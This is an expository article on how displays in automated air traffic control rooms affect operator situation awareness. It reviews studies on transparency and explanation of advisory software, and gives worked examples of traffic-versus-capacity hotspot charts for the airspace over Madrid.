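# Visual analytics and operator situation awareness in automated control rooms

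## Control rooms, automation and situation awareness

In a control room, a few operators watch over a system too large to see directly, such as a region's airspace or a national power grid, and act to keep it within safe limits. For a long time, their screens mainly showed the state of the system, and the operators worked out what it meant and what to do about it. Software now does a growing share of that work. It predicts where an overload will arise or where two aircraft will come too close, proposes a remedy and, in some designs, carries it out. The operators remain responsible for the result, so they have to know enough about what the software did to catch its mistakes.

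Human factors researchers study situation awareness, which is how much an operator knows about a situation while working in it. Visual analytics researchers build interactive displays, linked to computation, that let people explore data and model output. Most trials combining the two fields have been in air traffic management.

### Two jobs, one afternoon

Air traffic services divide airspace into blocks called sectors, each handled by one controller or a small team. The example here is a busy summer afternoon in the upper airspace over Madrid, starting from the day before.

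A flow manager checks charts that compare the number of flights expected to enter each sector in each period with the sector's capacity. The charts show a hotspot in one sector tomorrow afternoon, a period in which predicted traffic exceeds capacity by more than a set margin. The flow manager can open an extra sector, so that more controllers share the traffic, or apply a flow measure, such as holding some flights on the ground or capping the altitude of others so that they pass underneath. Any of these may create a hotspot elsewhere, but the flights have not left yet, so the flow manager has time to try one, look at the new charts and perhaps try another.

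The next afternoon, a controller sees the same flights on a radar screen. Any two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and a predicted breach of that rule is called a conflict. Suppose one airliner is cruising at 37,000 feet while another climbs towards its path from 35,000. The controller has to notice the pair, choose which aircraft to turn, slow or hold down, radio the instruction, and check that the pilot repeats it correctly and the aircraft complies, all while the other traffic keeps moving. *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, describes a NASA simulation of one high-altitude sector. With traffic at present-day levels, the sector peaked at 18 aircraft, and controllers issued a solution within 30 seconds for 59% of the conflicts they had found themselves. In United States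 centres, the radar controller talks to the pilots and may have a partner, the data controller, who telephones neighbouring sectors and helps out when traffic builds up.

This difference in pace matters for every display either person might use. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues tested prototypes for both jobs with Spanish operational staff. The flow tool processed a full day of traffic one day ahead, while the conflict tool projected flights ten minutes ahead and recalculated every 30 seconds.

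### Perceiving, comprehending, projecting

Controllers use "the picture" to mean their constantly updated understanding of the traffic. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley gave this idea its most widely used definition, which has three levels. Perception is taking in the relevant facts, such as that one aircraft is level at 37,000 feet and another is climbing through 35,000. Comprehension is understanding what those facts mean for the job, for instance that the climbing aircraft is cleared to an altitude above the other and will therefore cross its level. Projection is predicting what will happen next, for instance that the two will be too close in about four minutes at the present rate of climb.

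People can fail at any of the three. *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) examines 14 real cases in which air traffic controllers at the Atlanta centre let aircraft come closer than the rules allow. In some, the controller missed a pilot's faulty readback of an instruction, which is a failure of perception. In one, the controller wrongly assumed that an aircraft would descend at the usual rate. The paper classes this as a failure of comprehension, an over-reliance on default expectations. In other cases, controllers had all the facts in front of them but misjudged how quickly two aircraft with different climb rates would close on each other.

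Situation awareness seems to fail most often at the level of perception. Endsley and Rodgers cite a tally by Jones and Endsley of 33 incidents involving controllers, in which 69% of the problems occurred in perception, 19% in comprehension and 12% in projection. The incidents came from voluntary reports, so the proportions are rough. In about half of the perception failures, the controller did not look at data or did not keep watching it, mostly because another task had drawn attention away. More data on the screen would not obviously have helped those controllers.

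### Out of the loop

Automation can weaken awareness at each level. Perception suffers when people stop checking something because a machine checks it, or when a new system removes a cue nobody had recognized as information. Air traffic controllers used to handle a paper strip for each flight and could judge from the thickness of the stack how busy they were about to be. An electronic list may not provide that cue. Comprehension suffers because people who passively receive results do less of the combining of information that produces understanding. They may also form their own theory of how the software works, and then be surprised by an action the theory does not cover. The threat to projection is more of an inference. Controllers who leave forecasting to a tool would have less of a forecast of their own to fall back on when the tool is wrong.

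Researchers describe operators as out of the loop when they have lost track of an automated process, are slow to notice that it has gone wrong, and then need time to understand its state before they can act usefully. *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002) cites a study by Billings that traced six major aircraft accidents to failures to monitor an automated system. Willems and Heiney add that operators gradually lose the manual skills they need to take over.

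One approach is to make supervising operators keep checking the traffic, so that they stay aware enough to control it manually. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder put a small window beside the radar screen that shows yes-or-no questions about the traffic, each with a countdown bar, and a running score of right and wrong answers.

### What simulations have measured

Endsley and Rodgers studied a task close to pure monitoring. Twenty certified controllers watched ten-minute replays of the 14 Atlanta errors without controlling anything. The screen went blank twice in each replay, and the controllers marked on an empty map the aircraft they knew to be there. They reported 67% of the aircraft present. For those, they gave the right altitude 60% of the time and the right heading 48% of the time. In an earlier simulation by Mogford and Tansley, trainees who were actively controlling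 traffic scored 73% on altitude and 82% on heading.

The gap between the two studies is in the expected direction, but watching rather than controlling was not the only difference between them. The traffic also differed, and the Atlanta replays averaged about 13 aircraft, while that centre typically had about eight. Another result is harder to discount. Two minutes before the error, in ten of the 14 replays, none of the four controllers watching had identified the pair that was about to come too close, although these situations had already caught out the controller working them.

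Willems and Heiney, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, tested automation directly. Sixteen controllers worked simulated traffic in pairs, taking turns as radar and data controller, under light and heavy loads. They had one of three set-ups:

- paper flight strips and no automation;
- an electronic aircraft list that flagged predicted conflicts;
- the same list plus a map of the conflicts and a trial planner, in which a controller could enter a new route, speed or altitude and see whether the conflict went away.

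Willems and Heiney found that more automation lowered situation awareness overall, but their detailed results were less consistent. When controllers were asked to click on every aircraft that met a condition, such as still needing to be handed over to the next sector, the share of correct answers fell as automation rose, but this trend missed the study's threshold for significance. On several other measures, controllers with the middle set-up, a bare electronic list, did worst. They answered questions about the current situation more slowly than those with the full tool, and they knew least about where each aircraft was heading next. Willems and Heiney suggest that the list replaced the familiar strips without providing a picture, while the full tool at least included a map. If they are right, what the display let controllers see mattered as much as how much work the software did.

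Two weaknesses in the study affect all these findings. None of the controllers had trained on the tool before coming to the laboratory. Because of a scheduling mistake, ten of the 16 also did not work under every condition, so the researchers replaced the missing data with overall averages. Heavy traffic lowered awareness more consistently than automation did. The two also seem to interact, since with the full tool, controllers rated their own awareness of potential violations lower when traffic was heavy. The data controller then faced competing demands to operate the tool and help a busy colleague, and Willems and Heiney expected that in practice the tool would often go unused at such moments.

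*How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, by Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, describes a 2015 NASA simulation in which eight retired air traffic controllers resolved conflicts with and without having to detect them first. In one condition they searched for conflicts themselves, as controllers do today. In the other, the radar screen showed no traffic until software detected a conflict, then showed all the traffic with the conflicting pair highlighted. The controllers answered awareness questions about equally well either way, with between 70% and 78% correct in every combination of task and traffic. Without the detection task, they reported a lower workload but took about a second longer to answer (7.1 seconds against 6.1), a difference the researchers doubt matters much.

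A companion analysis by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues found a difference in how controllers solved conflicts that the awareness scores did not capture. Controllers who had found a conflict themselves often fitted its solution into a longer plan, sometimes deliberately waiting so that one instruction would set up the next. Those who had the conflict pointed out to them tended to "see and fix". They were also slower to respond across all the runs, issuing a solution within 30 seconds in 49% of cases against 59%. This difference nearly disappears in the hour-long runs alone (51% against 53%), so it is weak evidence for any claim about speed. The change in style may also be partly due to the blackout. The screen went dark again once a conflict was solved, so a controller who had turned an aircraft off its route had to switch the display back on manually to return it to that route, whereas an altitude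 change was less trouble.

### Who acts first

A person's risk of falling out of the loop depends on who initiates an action. The European ATM Master Plan, which guides the modernisation of Europe's air traffic systems, grades automation partly on that basis, and Valle and colleagues built their trials around its first three levels. At levels 1 and 2, the software gives increasing support while the human initiates every action. In the trials, flow managers at level 1 worked much as they do today, and at level 2 the software proposed solutions and the operator decided whether to implement them. At level 3, the software implements the solutions and the human monitors.

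The flow managers thought level 3 was feasible, but the controllers were divided. Their worry, a classic one, was that after years of monitoring they would no longer have the skill to take back a complicated situation. Valle and colleagues made the conflict tool malfunction in some level 3 runs, and the controller noticed and took over every time, which the researchers say they expected. But these were well-trained controllers who had recently done the job by hand, and the exercise lasted only three days, so the runs do not test what happens after years of monitoring.

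A second scale, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), uses the same numbers with different meanings. Level 1 is "assistance to human", level 2 is "human-AI teaming" and level 3 is "advanced automation". When EASA released its revised guidance in March 2024, the trade outlet AIN (2024) quoted the agency as saying that level 2 opens the way to systems that make decisions automatically. At the Master Plan's level 2, a person still makes the decisions.

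### Display, transparency, explanation

A plain traffic display shows the position, altitude and speed of the two airliners over Madrid. Even an excellent one may show nothing about the automation. Transparency is how far a display reveals what the automation is doing, what it relies on and what it predicts. Here, a transparent display would show that the automation has detected a conflict, is using particular flight plans and radar tracks, and predicts that the aircraft will pass 3 miles apart in four minutes. An explanation gives operators the reason, in terms they can use, why the automation chose one action over another, such as turning the climbing aircraft instead of stopping its climb.

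Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (ATCOs are air traffic control officers), show that a tool can provide transparency or an understandable explanation without providing both. A tool that exposed the workings of its neural network would be transparent, but useless to a controller who could not follow them. A tool that warned that flight paths would converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes would give the controller an understandable reason for the alert without revealing its internal logic. That warning would not, however, give a reason for preferring a particular manoeuvre.

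Researchers define "explainability" and "transparency" differently. Valle and colleagues use "explainability" for information about a model's inner mechanisms and "transparency" for the further step of making such explanations comprehensible through visuals, text or examples. Fennedy and colleagues use the terms in nearly the opposite way. It is therefore safer to compare trials by what was on the screen than by which term the researchers used.

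EASA, as quoted by Fennedy and colleagues, defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with a suitable level of detail and at a suitable time. EASA distinguishes two kinds by audience. Operational explainability serves the end user, here the controller or flow manager on shift. Development explainability serves the engineers who build a system and those who audit it, and EASA's guidance groups it with analysis after operations. Someone investigating a past malfunction can study a decision tree for a day, but a controller does not have even ten seconds for it. The guidance is not yet binding; EASA describes it as a first set of objectives that will feed into formal rules.

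Visual analytics is one way to serve people with such different amounts of time, because the user decides how much detail to see, rather than the designer, as with a fixed display. The flow tool that Valle and colleagues tested opened with an overview of demand, imbalances and delays. From there, a flow manager could compare two or more solutions for the same flights side by side, step through how the software had arrived at one of them, or narrow the view to a sector and a period, and then to a single flight and the reasons for its delay.

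The flow managers said that the tool helped them maintain their awareness of the situation, but that it contained too much information. They said they would never consult the step-by-step calculation during operations, though it might be useful in training or certification. The controllers, who had a much simpler table of conflicts and proposed instructions, mostly thought that with so little time before a conflict, further information would not have changed what they understood. These are opinions from questionnaires, observation and debriefings, and people can be wrong about what helps them. It therefore remains unclear whether showing operators more information improves their understanding without taking more time and attention than they can spare.

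## Deciding what operators need to know, and when

Designers of these displays have often built a diagram or a table of reasons from their own idea of a good explanation, then asked controllers to try it only at the end. Fennedy and colleagues think this may be too late. In some trials, controllers preferred the version with no explanation, perhaps because the explanations answered questions they weren't asking. The alternative is to decide which questions a display should answer before designing it.

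### From decisions to requirements

Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, analyse what each kind of user needs before choosing an explanation method. They distinguish trained operators, who want detail specific to their trade, from ordinary users, developers and regulators. For a control room, the analysis can take four steps, which the example of the two airliners over Madrid will illustrate. The software now advises turning the climbing aircraft to the right.

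A designer starts by listing the operator's decisions. The controller must decide whether the conflict is real, whether to accept the turn or do something else, when to radio the instruction, and when to send the aircraft back to its route. "Monitor the automation" does not belong on the list because it is not a decision, and without a decision nobody can work out what information the operator needs.

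The next step is to work out how much time is available for each decision. If the aircraft will be closest to each other in four minutes, the controller has much less than four minutes to think, because the radio call, the pilot's readback and the turn all take time, and other aircraft also need attention. The controller may have a few seconds to read the advisory. A flow manager considering a measure for tomorrow's hotspot has hours.

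The designer then lists the information each decision requires. To accept the turn, the controller needs to know which aircraft turns, which way and how far, what miss distance the turn will produce, and whether the turn sends the aircraft towards a third one. To send the aircraft back, the controller needs to know when the two aircraft will be safely past each other.

Finally, the designer crosses out whatever information the controller already has. The radar screen shows positions and altitudes, so the remaining candidates for display are the climb rate the software assumed, the other manoeuvres it tried, and the traffic beyond the sector boundary that it took into account.

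Operators may also have information the software lacks. A fairly clear test of whether one of the software's assumptions deserves space on the screen is whether an operator might know it to be wrong. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a planning agent that works around three constraints. Its human partner knows, from intelligence reports the agent cannot read, that one of the three is unimportant. If the display lists the constraints, the human can tell the agent to ignore that one. Otherwise the human may never realise that the plan is worse than it need be. Similarly, the controller of a flight over Madrid may have just heard the pilot ask to stay left of a thunderstorm.

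### What the automation is doing, why, and what it expects

For the third step, designers can borrow a checklist from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, drew it up for people who supervise robots and other autonomous systems, and based it on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Applied to the Madrid advisory, with invented details, it looks like this:

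- Level 1 covers the automation's current state, goals and proposed actions. The software wants to keep the pair at least 5 miles apart and proposes a right turn of 15 degrees.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Stopping the climb at 36,000 feet would put the aircraft in the way of a third one at that altitude.
- Level 3 covers its projections, with the likelihood of success and the uncertainty. After the turn, the two will pass 7 miles apart, give or take a mile.

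The resemblance to Endsley's levels is slightly misleading. In Endsley's account, comprehension builds on perception, and projection builds on both. Chen and colleagues treat their own levels as different kinds of information, and a display might leave out any of them. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the reasoning.

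They also do not expect transparency to raise trust. If the software is unreliable, a display that reveals this should make operators trust it less. The aim is for operators to accept advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong, so a display that only made them accept more advisories would be a poor one.

Most of the early evidence on how well the levels work comes from unmanned vehicles. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an experiment by Selkowitz and others with a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display, which showed level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels, or all three plus extra information about uncertainty. With all three levels, they understood the robot's reasoning better than with levels 1 and 2, and they predicted its future state better than with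 either smaller set. Workload did not differ between the displays. Adding projections improved comprehension, which is a little surprising, but the projections may have helped participants see why the robot acted as it did.

The extra uncertainty information brought no further benefit. However, the display showed it as halos around the icons for things the robot had perceived, so the result has little bearing on uncertainty about a forecast. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a more encouraging experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in which the version with uncertainty information raised participants' rate of correctly rejecting bad advice by 14% and their correct use of good advice by 2%. If that pattern carries over to control rooms, uncertainty information would help operators mainly when the software is wrong, which is when they most need help.

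### Live displays and later explanations

Chen's model barely covers when to show each kind of information. In the webinar *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley distinguishes transparency from explanation mainly by timing. Transparency that supports situation awareness covers the present and near future, while explanation mostly covers the past and builds the operator's mental model, a working idea of how the software behaves.

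The National Academies committee, drawing on Endsley's earlier work, says that people in fast-moving operations will base their decisions mainly on the live display, and that explanations will help them later by improving their mental model. When there is time to read an explanation before deciding, it can affect the decision itself. On this account, a flow manager could use an explanation while choosing a measure, and a controller would mostly use one after the shift.

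Opinions differ on where to draw that line. One argument is that software which keeps learning makes live transparency more important, because the operator's mental model will often be out of date. The committee also reports an opposing view, from Miller, that people in demanding operations have no attention left for evaluating the software, so their understanding must come from training and briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. The committee leaves the matter to further research. Designers may be able to resolve part of the dispute by separating information that varies between cases from information that stays the same. Training cannot tell a controller the predicted miss distance in a particular case, but if the software generally prefers turns to altitude changes, the controller can learn that once and does not need to read it with every advisory.

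The committee also divides uncertainty more finely than Chen, who places it with the projections. Following a model by Endsley and Jones, the committee distinguishes uncertainty in the data, in the software's interpretation of the data, in the software's projections, and about whether the chosen action will work. The type of uncertainty affects what a controller should do, such as checking where the aircraft is if its radar track is unreliable, or asking the pilot how fast it can climb if the climb rate is uncertain.

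### A taxonomy from drone traffic

Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, organise everything around the solution that an algorithm proposes. Their case is software that routes drones around crewed aircraft near Rotterdam The Hague Airport under human supervision. They distinguish three kinds of transparency, covering seven categories of information:

- Operational transparency covers the solution, its purpose and its expected outcomes.
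- Domain transparency covers the limits that bind people and software alike, such as separation standards or how far a drone can fly on its remaining battery.
- Engineering transparency covers the other solutions the algorithm explored, the costs it assigned to them and the process by which it searched.

Domain transparency is the most useful addition. Chen's model includes constraints as part of the automation's reasoning, whereas Zou and Borst treat them as facts about the world that operators can inspect without having to trust the software. A supervisor who can see that the battery limits routes to a narrow corridor can judge a route within it directly.

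Zou and Borst asked 12 licensed air traffic controllers and 12 drone experts to rate the usefulness of 20 items of information. Both groups rated operational transparency clearly above engineering transparency. One controller wanted to know why the software gave a route and what its disadvantages were, but added, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful." More than a quarter of the controllers said they would never display the algorithm's inner workings.

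Engineering information seemed more valuable when the automation had failed to find a route, but the statistical support for this is weak. Controllers rated it significantly higher in the failure scenario than in a complex scenario with many drones, though not significantly higher than in a simple one, and the drone experts' ratings showed no significant differences between scenarios at that stage. Both groups also rated the information for the failure scenario only from written descriptions, because Zou and Borst left that scenario out when they showed people the pictures.

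Drone experts liked to see the probability that two aircraft would come too close, but controllers put more weight on where it would happen and how close the aircraft would be. One controller objected that air traffic control "does not control considering probability". So although a checklist may call for uncertainty, a margin in miles may be more useful to a controller than a percentage. Respondents rated a plain map of the wind lowest among the constraints. Zou and Borst suggest showing how the wind affects the drones instead, for instance by marking areas where they cannot safely fly.

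Zou and Borst also asked the respondents to sort the items into groups, and they consider the result close to their taxonomy, but the match looks looser than that. Respondents generally grouped the domain limits with the solution and the software's goals with its inner workings, whereas the taxonomy counts goals as operational. Perhaps operators see a goal such as "minimise distance flown" as a machine setting rather than something to watch.

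The three accounts largely agree that the live display should show what the software intends to do and what it expects to happen. They differ over when to show the reasons for its actions. Chen and colleagues give reasons a level of their own but allow designers to omit it under time pressure, while Endsley leaves explanation mostly for afterwards. Zou and Borst in effect divide the reasons into the limits on any solution and the algorithm's search for one, and would make both available on demand. Their division probably suits controllers best. The answer to "why not just stop the climb?" is usually a fact about the traffic, such as a third aircraft at 36,000 feet, which the controller can check on the radar screen.

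In *Solution space path planning*, Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) present a route planner for crewed aircraft that leaves its entire search open to inspection. They say that whether people understand the search is a separate question that requires tests with operators.

### What eight controllers said they wanted

Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four nations, each by video for two to three and a half hours. The controllers imagined a busy sector at peak traffic, in which an AI system detects a conflict and proposes turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. The researchers then went through eleven goals that a controller might have in dealing with such an advisory. For each goal, they asked whether the controller would accept the advice, whether they would need an explanation and, if so, what it should explain.

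All eight controllers wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted them for learning from the software, and six for finding out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Demand was also strong when the safety of the advice was in question, or when the software seemed to favour one of two equally urgent aircraft. Half wanted an explanation for each of the goals of settling a disagreement with the software, improving on its advice, and weighing the effects on another sector, while the others did not or were undecided. One controller remarked that an advisory mostly needed no explanation once it had been rejected.

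When the advice matched their own assessment, all eight would accept it and seven needed no explanation. The eighth wanted the option of looking at one if there was time. Skipping the explanation makes sense as a way to save attention, but a mistake shared by the person and the software can then go unnoticed. If software had used the same wrong rate of descent that the Atlanta controller assumed for an aircraft, its advice would have matched the controller's assessment, and the controller would have had no reason to ask for an explanation.

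The answers about trust were less expected. When asked to imagine doubting a new system, five of the eight controllers said explanations were unnecessary, and one of them pointed out that someone who distrusts the software will also distrust its explanations. Another controller wanted explanations to become comfortable with the system, and two wanted them on demand. Fennedy and colleagues still say that explanations build trust. That may be true over months of use, but these answers hardly support it.

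The controllers then ranked the goals by importance. Safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5 out of eleven. Reporting (9.25) and communicating with supervisors (9.5) came last, and one controller called such work more suited to managers. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant (p = 0.098), but with eight people the test could easily have missed a real difference. Taken at face value, the rankings suggest that controllers most wanted explanations for the tasks they considered least important. This may be because someone writing a report has to give reasons and has time to read them, while a controller about to issue an instruction might only need to see that the miss distance is large enough.

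A simpler reason for the unanimity about reports is how the researchers worded the goal. They told the controllers they needed to document "your action and its rationale", and described the supervisor goal as having to explain why the advice was the safest option. Both descriptions already call for reasons, so it would be hard to say no to an explanation. The near-unanimous "no" when the controller and software agree seems more informative, because that goal's wording doesn't call for reasons.

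These numbers are weak evidence. Even if the eight had been a random sample of the world's controllers, eight out of eight would be compatible with a true proportion as low as about 63%. Only three held a rating for area control, the kind of work the Madrid controller does. All eight were predicting how they would behave with a system they had never used, and they had no traffic to handle while they answered. Fennedy and colleagues call the study preliminary and ask for objective measures to follow.

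Interviews like these are good for finding needs that a designer had not thought of. If one controller explains convincingly why getting different advice for two similar conflicts would be troubling, the need is real enough to design for and test. Simulator studies are needed to find out how common the need is and whether meeting it leads to better decisions.

### One advisory at four moments

The table below applies all this to the Madrid advisory. The details are invented, and the allocation is a starting point for testing.

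| When | What to show | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| At once | "Turn right 15 degrees"; both aircraft highlighted; miss distance 7 miles with the turn, 3 without; a warning if the radar data are doubtful | Deciding whether to accept, change or reject the advisory |
| On request | The third aircraft at 36,000 feet, which rules out stopping the climb; the assumed climb rate; the range of likely miss distances; effects on the next sector | Settling a disagreement, or correcting an assumption |
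| In training | Pairs of similar conflicts with different advice; the software's general preferences; cases that it handles badly | Building an accurate mental model |
| In later review | A replay of the traffic and of the display as it was; the data used; the alternatives and their costs; what the controller did, and when | Writing reports and investigating errors |

Several of these choices are debatable. For example, Zou and Borst's respondents saw less value in knowing what would happen on the old path than on the new one. The table still includes one figure for the old path, the 3 miles, because without it the controller cannot judge whether there is a conflict to solve.

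For the second row, one of Fennedy's controllers proposed a "Why?" button that brings up a short text or highlights the relevant traffic on the radar screen. Another said that keywords would be enough and the English need not be perfect. A third preferred text or pictures to sound, which people can mishear.

The review row should preserve what the controller saw at the time, because an account written afterwards can differ from it. Two of the eight liked the idea that AI could write a report in a way that protects them, but an investigator would want a different kind of report.

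The table's weak point is that controllers who already agree with an advisory will seldom press the button. One remedy is to move an item to the first row whenever the advice depends on it. For example, if the climbing aircraft went up slightly faster than the software assumes, it would be 1,000 feet above the other aircraft before they met and would not need to turn. Because the advice depends on the assumed climb rate, that rate should appear automatically next to the advisory so that the controller can check it with the pilot.

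## Displaying traffic demand, capacity and hotspots

The flow manager's chart of predicted traffic against capacity can hide a real overload if the designer chooses the wrong measure of traffic or the wrong counting period.

### From flight plans to a chart

The software starts with a predicted trajectory for each flight, usually derived from the flight plan, and uses it to calculate when the flight enters and leaves each sector. It then counts the flights in each sector and period and compares the count with the sector's capacity. The tool that Valle and colleagues tested also used the schedule of open sectors, because splitting or merging sectors moves the boundaries and changes the counts. A misleading bar can therefore come from a wrong flight plan, a wrong sector schedule or an outdated capacity figure, and the chart does not show which of these is the cause.

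The capacity figure is itself an estimate. *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* (2026) lists factors that affect it, including the competence of the staff, the automation they use, the geography of the sector, thunderstorms and strikes. SKYbrary's *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* (2025) gives three ways to express capacity: entry counts, how busy the radio frequency is, and controller workload.

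Some systems predict demand without predicting individual trajectories. In *A Predictive Services Architecture for Efficient Airspace Operations*, Romani de Oliveira, Ayhan and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each of 1,534 United States sectors to predict the number of aircraft in each 15-minute period from the date, time and weather. Accuracy was high for the quietest and busiest sectors and lowest for those with roughly 100 to 200 flights a day. The researchers think the models did well in quiet sectors largely by predicting zero flights, so a good average score across the network would mean little. A count predicted this way also comes without a list of flights, so the flow manager has nothing to check and no obvious flight to delay.

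### Entry counts and occupancy counts

An entry count is the number of flights that enter a sector during a period. An occupancy count is the number inside the sector during a period, regardless of when they entered. *Hourly Entry Count Versus Occupancy Count Relationship* (Dalichampt and Plusquellec, 2007) defines both by a duration, which is the length of each counting period, and a step, which is the time between the start of one period and the start of the next. An entry count might have a duration of 60 minutes and a step of 20 minutes, while an occupancy count might have a duration and step of one minute each.

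The average number of aircraft in a sector equals the rate at which they enter multiplied by the average time they stay. If 40 enter in an hour and each stays 12 minutes, the average is eight. But if 20 of the 40 enter within the same ten minutes, all 20 will be inside at once. An hourly entry count does not show this peak, because it would also be 40 if the traffic were evenly spaced.

The number of aircraft inside a sector can vary widely for the same hourly entry count. Dalichampt and Plusquellec examined three months of summer 2006 traffic in a Maastricht centre sector with a capacity of about 38 entries an hour. Whenever exactly 38 aircraft entered in an hour, a flow manager looking only at hourly entries would have seen the same bar, but the number inside the sector during any five minutes ranged from 1 to 19. It was usually around 10, and for about a tenth of the time it was 15 or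 more.

Occupancy counts have weaknesses too. An aircraft that crosses the corner of a sector for two minutes adds little to occupancy, but the controller still has to answer the pilot, check for conflicts and hand the flight over. Occupancy is also harder to forecast than hourly entry counts. A flight that is five minutes late usually still enters within the same hour, but the delay can shift or remove a one-minute occupancy peak. Dalichampt and Plusquellec therefore advise using the more sensitive measures only for short look-ahead times.

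Entry counts and occupancy counts can be used together. EUROCONTROL's *Occupancy procedure* (2025) gives instructions for a live trial by the organisation, which coordinates traffic flow across Europe. Flow managers at nine air traffic service providers could request a limit on occupancy during short peaks and add a limit on entries to guard against sudden spikes. They could make these requests only on the day of the flights. One aim of the trial was to study how entry counts relate to occupancy, so the question was still open 18 years after Dalichampt and Plusquellec's note.

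### A hotspot that straddles the hour

Suppose the Madrid sector has a capacity of 40 entries an hour. Valle and colleagues' software treated demand above 110% of capacity as a hotspot, which here means more than 44. These are the predicted entries for each 20 minutes:

| From | 09:00 | 09:20 | 09:40 | 10:00 | 10:20 | 10:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10 | 14 | 18 | 17 | 9 | 8 |

A chart with one bar per clock hour shows 42 entries from 09:00 and 34 from 10:00, so no hotspot appears. But 49 aircraft (14 + 18 + 17) enter in the hour from 09:20. The chart hides this peak because the busiest 40 minutes, with 35 entries, are split between two bars at 10:00. A sliding window that starts a new hour every 20 minutes reveals the hotspot.

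Sliding windows can mislead in other ways. The bar for 49 is at 09:20, but the rush begins at 09:40, so a flow manager who takes 09:20 as the start of the rush may hold the wrong flights. The bars also overlap, so adding them up can count the same flight three times. Printing the entries for each 20-minute period under the bars lets the flow manager see when the rush begins and which bars share flights.

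The 10% margin is also a choice. *Regulation Zero 2* (Hoang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts any excess over capacity as a hotspot, so the hour from 09:00, with 42 entries, would qualify. A margin spares flow managers from reacting to an excess of one or two flights, which may only be forecast error, but it also hides small overloads that are real. Drawing capacity and the hotspot threshold as separate lines would let flow managers see which hours fall between them.

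### Where the delayed flights go

To clear the hotspot, the flow manager must remove at least five entries from the hour starting at 09:20. The table compares two ways to do this. Remedy A delays five of the flights due between 09:20 and 09:40 by an hour. Remedy B delays five of the flights due between 10:00 and 10:20 by 20 minutes.

| Hour from | No action | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
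| 09:00 | 42 | 37 | 42 |
| 09:20 | 49 | 44 | 44 |
| 09:40 | 44 | 49 | 44 |
| 10:00 | 34 | 39 | 34 |

Remedy A adds 300 minutes of delay and moves the hotspot 20 minutes later without shrinking it, while Remedy B adds 100 minutes and clears it. A chart that stopped at the end of the original hotspot would make the two remedies look equally good. Hoang and colleagues observe that the best flights to delay usually have spare capacity in the periods just after the hotspot, which a flow manager can see on a chart as a dip in demand.

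A flight that leaves 20 minutes late reaches every sector on its route about 20 minutes late, and five such flights can overload a sector that was just within its limit. For one hotspot in Spanish airspace in July 2023, Hoang and colleagues selected a group of flights with similar routes as candidates for delay. These flights also crossed the airspace around Paris, so delaying them to relieve the Spanish hotspot would have changed the traffic counts in France.

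Their broader results suggest that local charts are a poor guide to such effects. They examined 5,620 groups of flights taken from randomly chosen hotspots. A group's contribution to the overloaded periods predicted fairly well how much delaying it would relieve those periods, but was almost no help in predicting the relief across the whole network. Interactions between measures could also remove up to half of their potential benefit. These figures come from simulated delays on real European traffic, without flow managers taking part, so they don't show how often an experienced person would foresee the problem.

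### Bars, maps and timelines

A bar chart lets the flow manager read one sector precisely, but they can watch only a few charts at once. In the example, someone who kept the Madrid chart open would see the 09:20 hotspot disappear but might never open the chart for another sector that the delayed flights had overloaded. A short list of the sectors whose counts have risen since the last change would draw attention to that sector.

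A map shows neighbouring sectors, but only for one period at a time, and it is hard to read where sectors lie on top of each other at different heights. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues coloured a map of the United States by predicted aircraft count, from green to red, and note that the stacking makes their picture only notional. Colouring by percentage of capacity instead of count accounts for differences between sectors, since 30 aircraft may be routine in one and too many in another. A flow manager could detect hidden hotspots by comparing the number visible on the map with the number in a plain list.

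A timeline gives each sector a row and each period a column, and colours each cell by how full the sector will be. A flow manager can follow a hotspot as it moves to a later period or another row, so the timeline is probably the best of the three displays for judging a flow measure. The colours are imprecise, because 44 and 45 entries get different colours while 45 and 60 may get the same one. Printing the number in the cell helps. None of the three is enough alone, and a flow manager will probably want a timeline to find the problem and a bar chart to examine it.

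### Uncertain departures and weather

All these charts show a forecast without showing its uncertainty. Remedy B leaves exactly 44 entries in the hour from 09:20. Suppose that six of those flights are due near the edges of the hour and each has a one-in-four chance of moving out of it, while six flights due just outside have the same chance of moving in. The expected count is still 44, so the chart shows no hotspot, but the chance of more than 44 entries, and therefore of a hotspot, is about 37%.

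That calculation assumes that the flights are delayed independently. A thunderstorm delays many of them together, so the errors no longer tend to cancel. The storm also lowers capacity. If it reduced the sector's capacity to 36, the hotspot threshold would fall to 39.6, and three of the four hours under remedy B would be hotspots.

A chart can show uncertainty in the traffic forecast by drawing a range on each bar. It can also shade flights still on the ground differently from those in the air, since a flight that has taken off can no longer be delayed at departure. For weather, two complete charts, one with the storm and one without, may be easier to use than a single chart with very wide ranges, because the flow manager can prepare a measure for each. Zou and Borst found that controllers disliked bare probabilities. Flow managers may not share this dislike, since they have hours to think,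 but that would need testing.

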